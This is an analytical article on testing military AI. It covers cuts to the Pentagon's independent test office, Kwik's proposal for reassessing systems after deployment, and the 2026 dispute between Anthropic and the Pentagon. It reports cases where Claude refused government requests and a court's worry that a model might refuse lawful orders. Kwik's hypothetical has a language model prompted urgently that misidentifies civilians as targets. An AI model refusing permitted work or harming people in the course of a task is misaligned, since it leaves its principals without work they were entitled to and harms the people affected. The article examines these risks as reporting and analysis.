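In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and said a review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. The office also faces the proposed two-thirds budget cut, even though the Senate's draft defence bill would have it check that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. Such testing needs people who spend months looking for new tricks, so it is among the hardest kinds to do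 with fewer staff.

Removing duplicate work could speed up testing without weakening it. But if the services test their own weapons and few outsiders examine the plans, perhaps nobody will notice that 3,000 trials without a failure covered only 30 scenarios. The money saved also looks small compared with the $53.6 billion the administration wants for drones.

The Pentagon already does some of its own testing of language models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought, describes the procedure for Claude. Before a new model is used operationally, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

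Anthropic also can't see the prompts the Pentagon sends to Claude afterwards. The maker of a model used in secret may never learn how it fails, so only the Pentagon can record those failures. Engineers can't update Claude as they would ordinary software, because each new model replaces the old one and needs new evidence.

### Testing again after deployment

Even careful testing before deployment will miss some failures. In the Asser Institute paper *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) argues that once armed forces have had a chance to learn from such failures, they should not treat them as unavoidable accidents. He wants armed forces to review a system again as new information comes in, and to monitor it during operations so that commanders can respond.

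In one of Kwik's two hypothetical examples, drones kill several civilians over a month because the software misidentifies a traditional clothing pattern viewed from a certain angle. Testers had checked local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents.

Combining incident reports can reveal a problem that a single platoon might reasonably call bad luck. Suppose each of five platoons has carried out 200 engagements with drones that supposedly make 1 error in 1,000. Each platoon has an 18% chance of seeing at least one error. But if all five see one, the force has had five errors in 1,000 engagements, and the chance of at least that many at that error rate is below 0.4%. Someone who collects all the reports could ground the drones after the third or fourth incident. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses could serve this purpose if units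 could read it quickly.

In the other example, officers under pressure word their questions to a language model urgently. The urgent wording leads the model to favor speed over accuracy, and it wrongly identifies civilians as targets. The officers learn of this only when a charity publishes a report a month later. Kwik notes that testers could have simulated a stressful operation but might still have missed the fault, because people who know they are in a simulation may word their questions differently.

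Kwik accepts that his proposal can't prevent the first failure and that a strict reading of the law of war may not require what he proposes. He also says that many of the practices already exist but are hard to carry out consistently. The charity in his second example shows how serious that difficulty is. Repeated assessment works only if someone finds out who was killed, and an army that seldom investigates its strikes will find few errors to learn from.

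### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about whether a supplier may bar its AI from autonomous weapons it considers unready. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

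Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

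The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Two days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. After the talks failed, he accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Yet the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what Claude should do at present than about whether to put it in a contract.

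Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. A crew with four seconds to fire wouldn't have time to call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

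On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from certain defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It found no sign that the company would sabotage its models, and noted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

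On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that, because Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its safety restrictions.

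The majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The California court had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work.

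The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear it, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

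The judges' rulings concerned procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Neither side appears to have published an error rate. Amodei's claim needs less proof than the opposite claim, because a force that wants to remove human approval should first show that the system works without it. The Pentagon is right that a supplier should not make the final decision on how a tested weapon is used, but it is weakening that argument by cutting its independent testing office.

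Testers could also measure the risk that worried the appeals court, which is that a model refuses a lawful order to fire and a threat is missed. They can count refusals the same way they count wrong engagements. If Claude obeyed 3,000 varied and realistic orders in a row, its refusal rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 for orders of that kind.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and in September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models. A new supplier's model is a bigger change than a software update, so the error rates that testers measured with Claude do not apply to its replacement. The new model should first run silently beside people, even in systems where officers had come to trust the old one.
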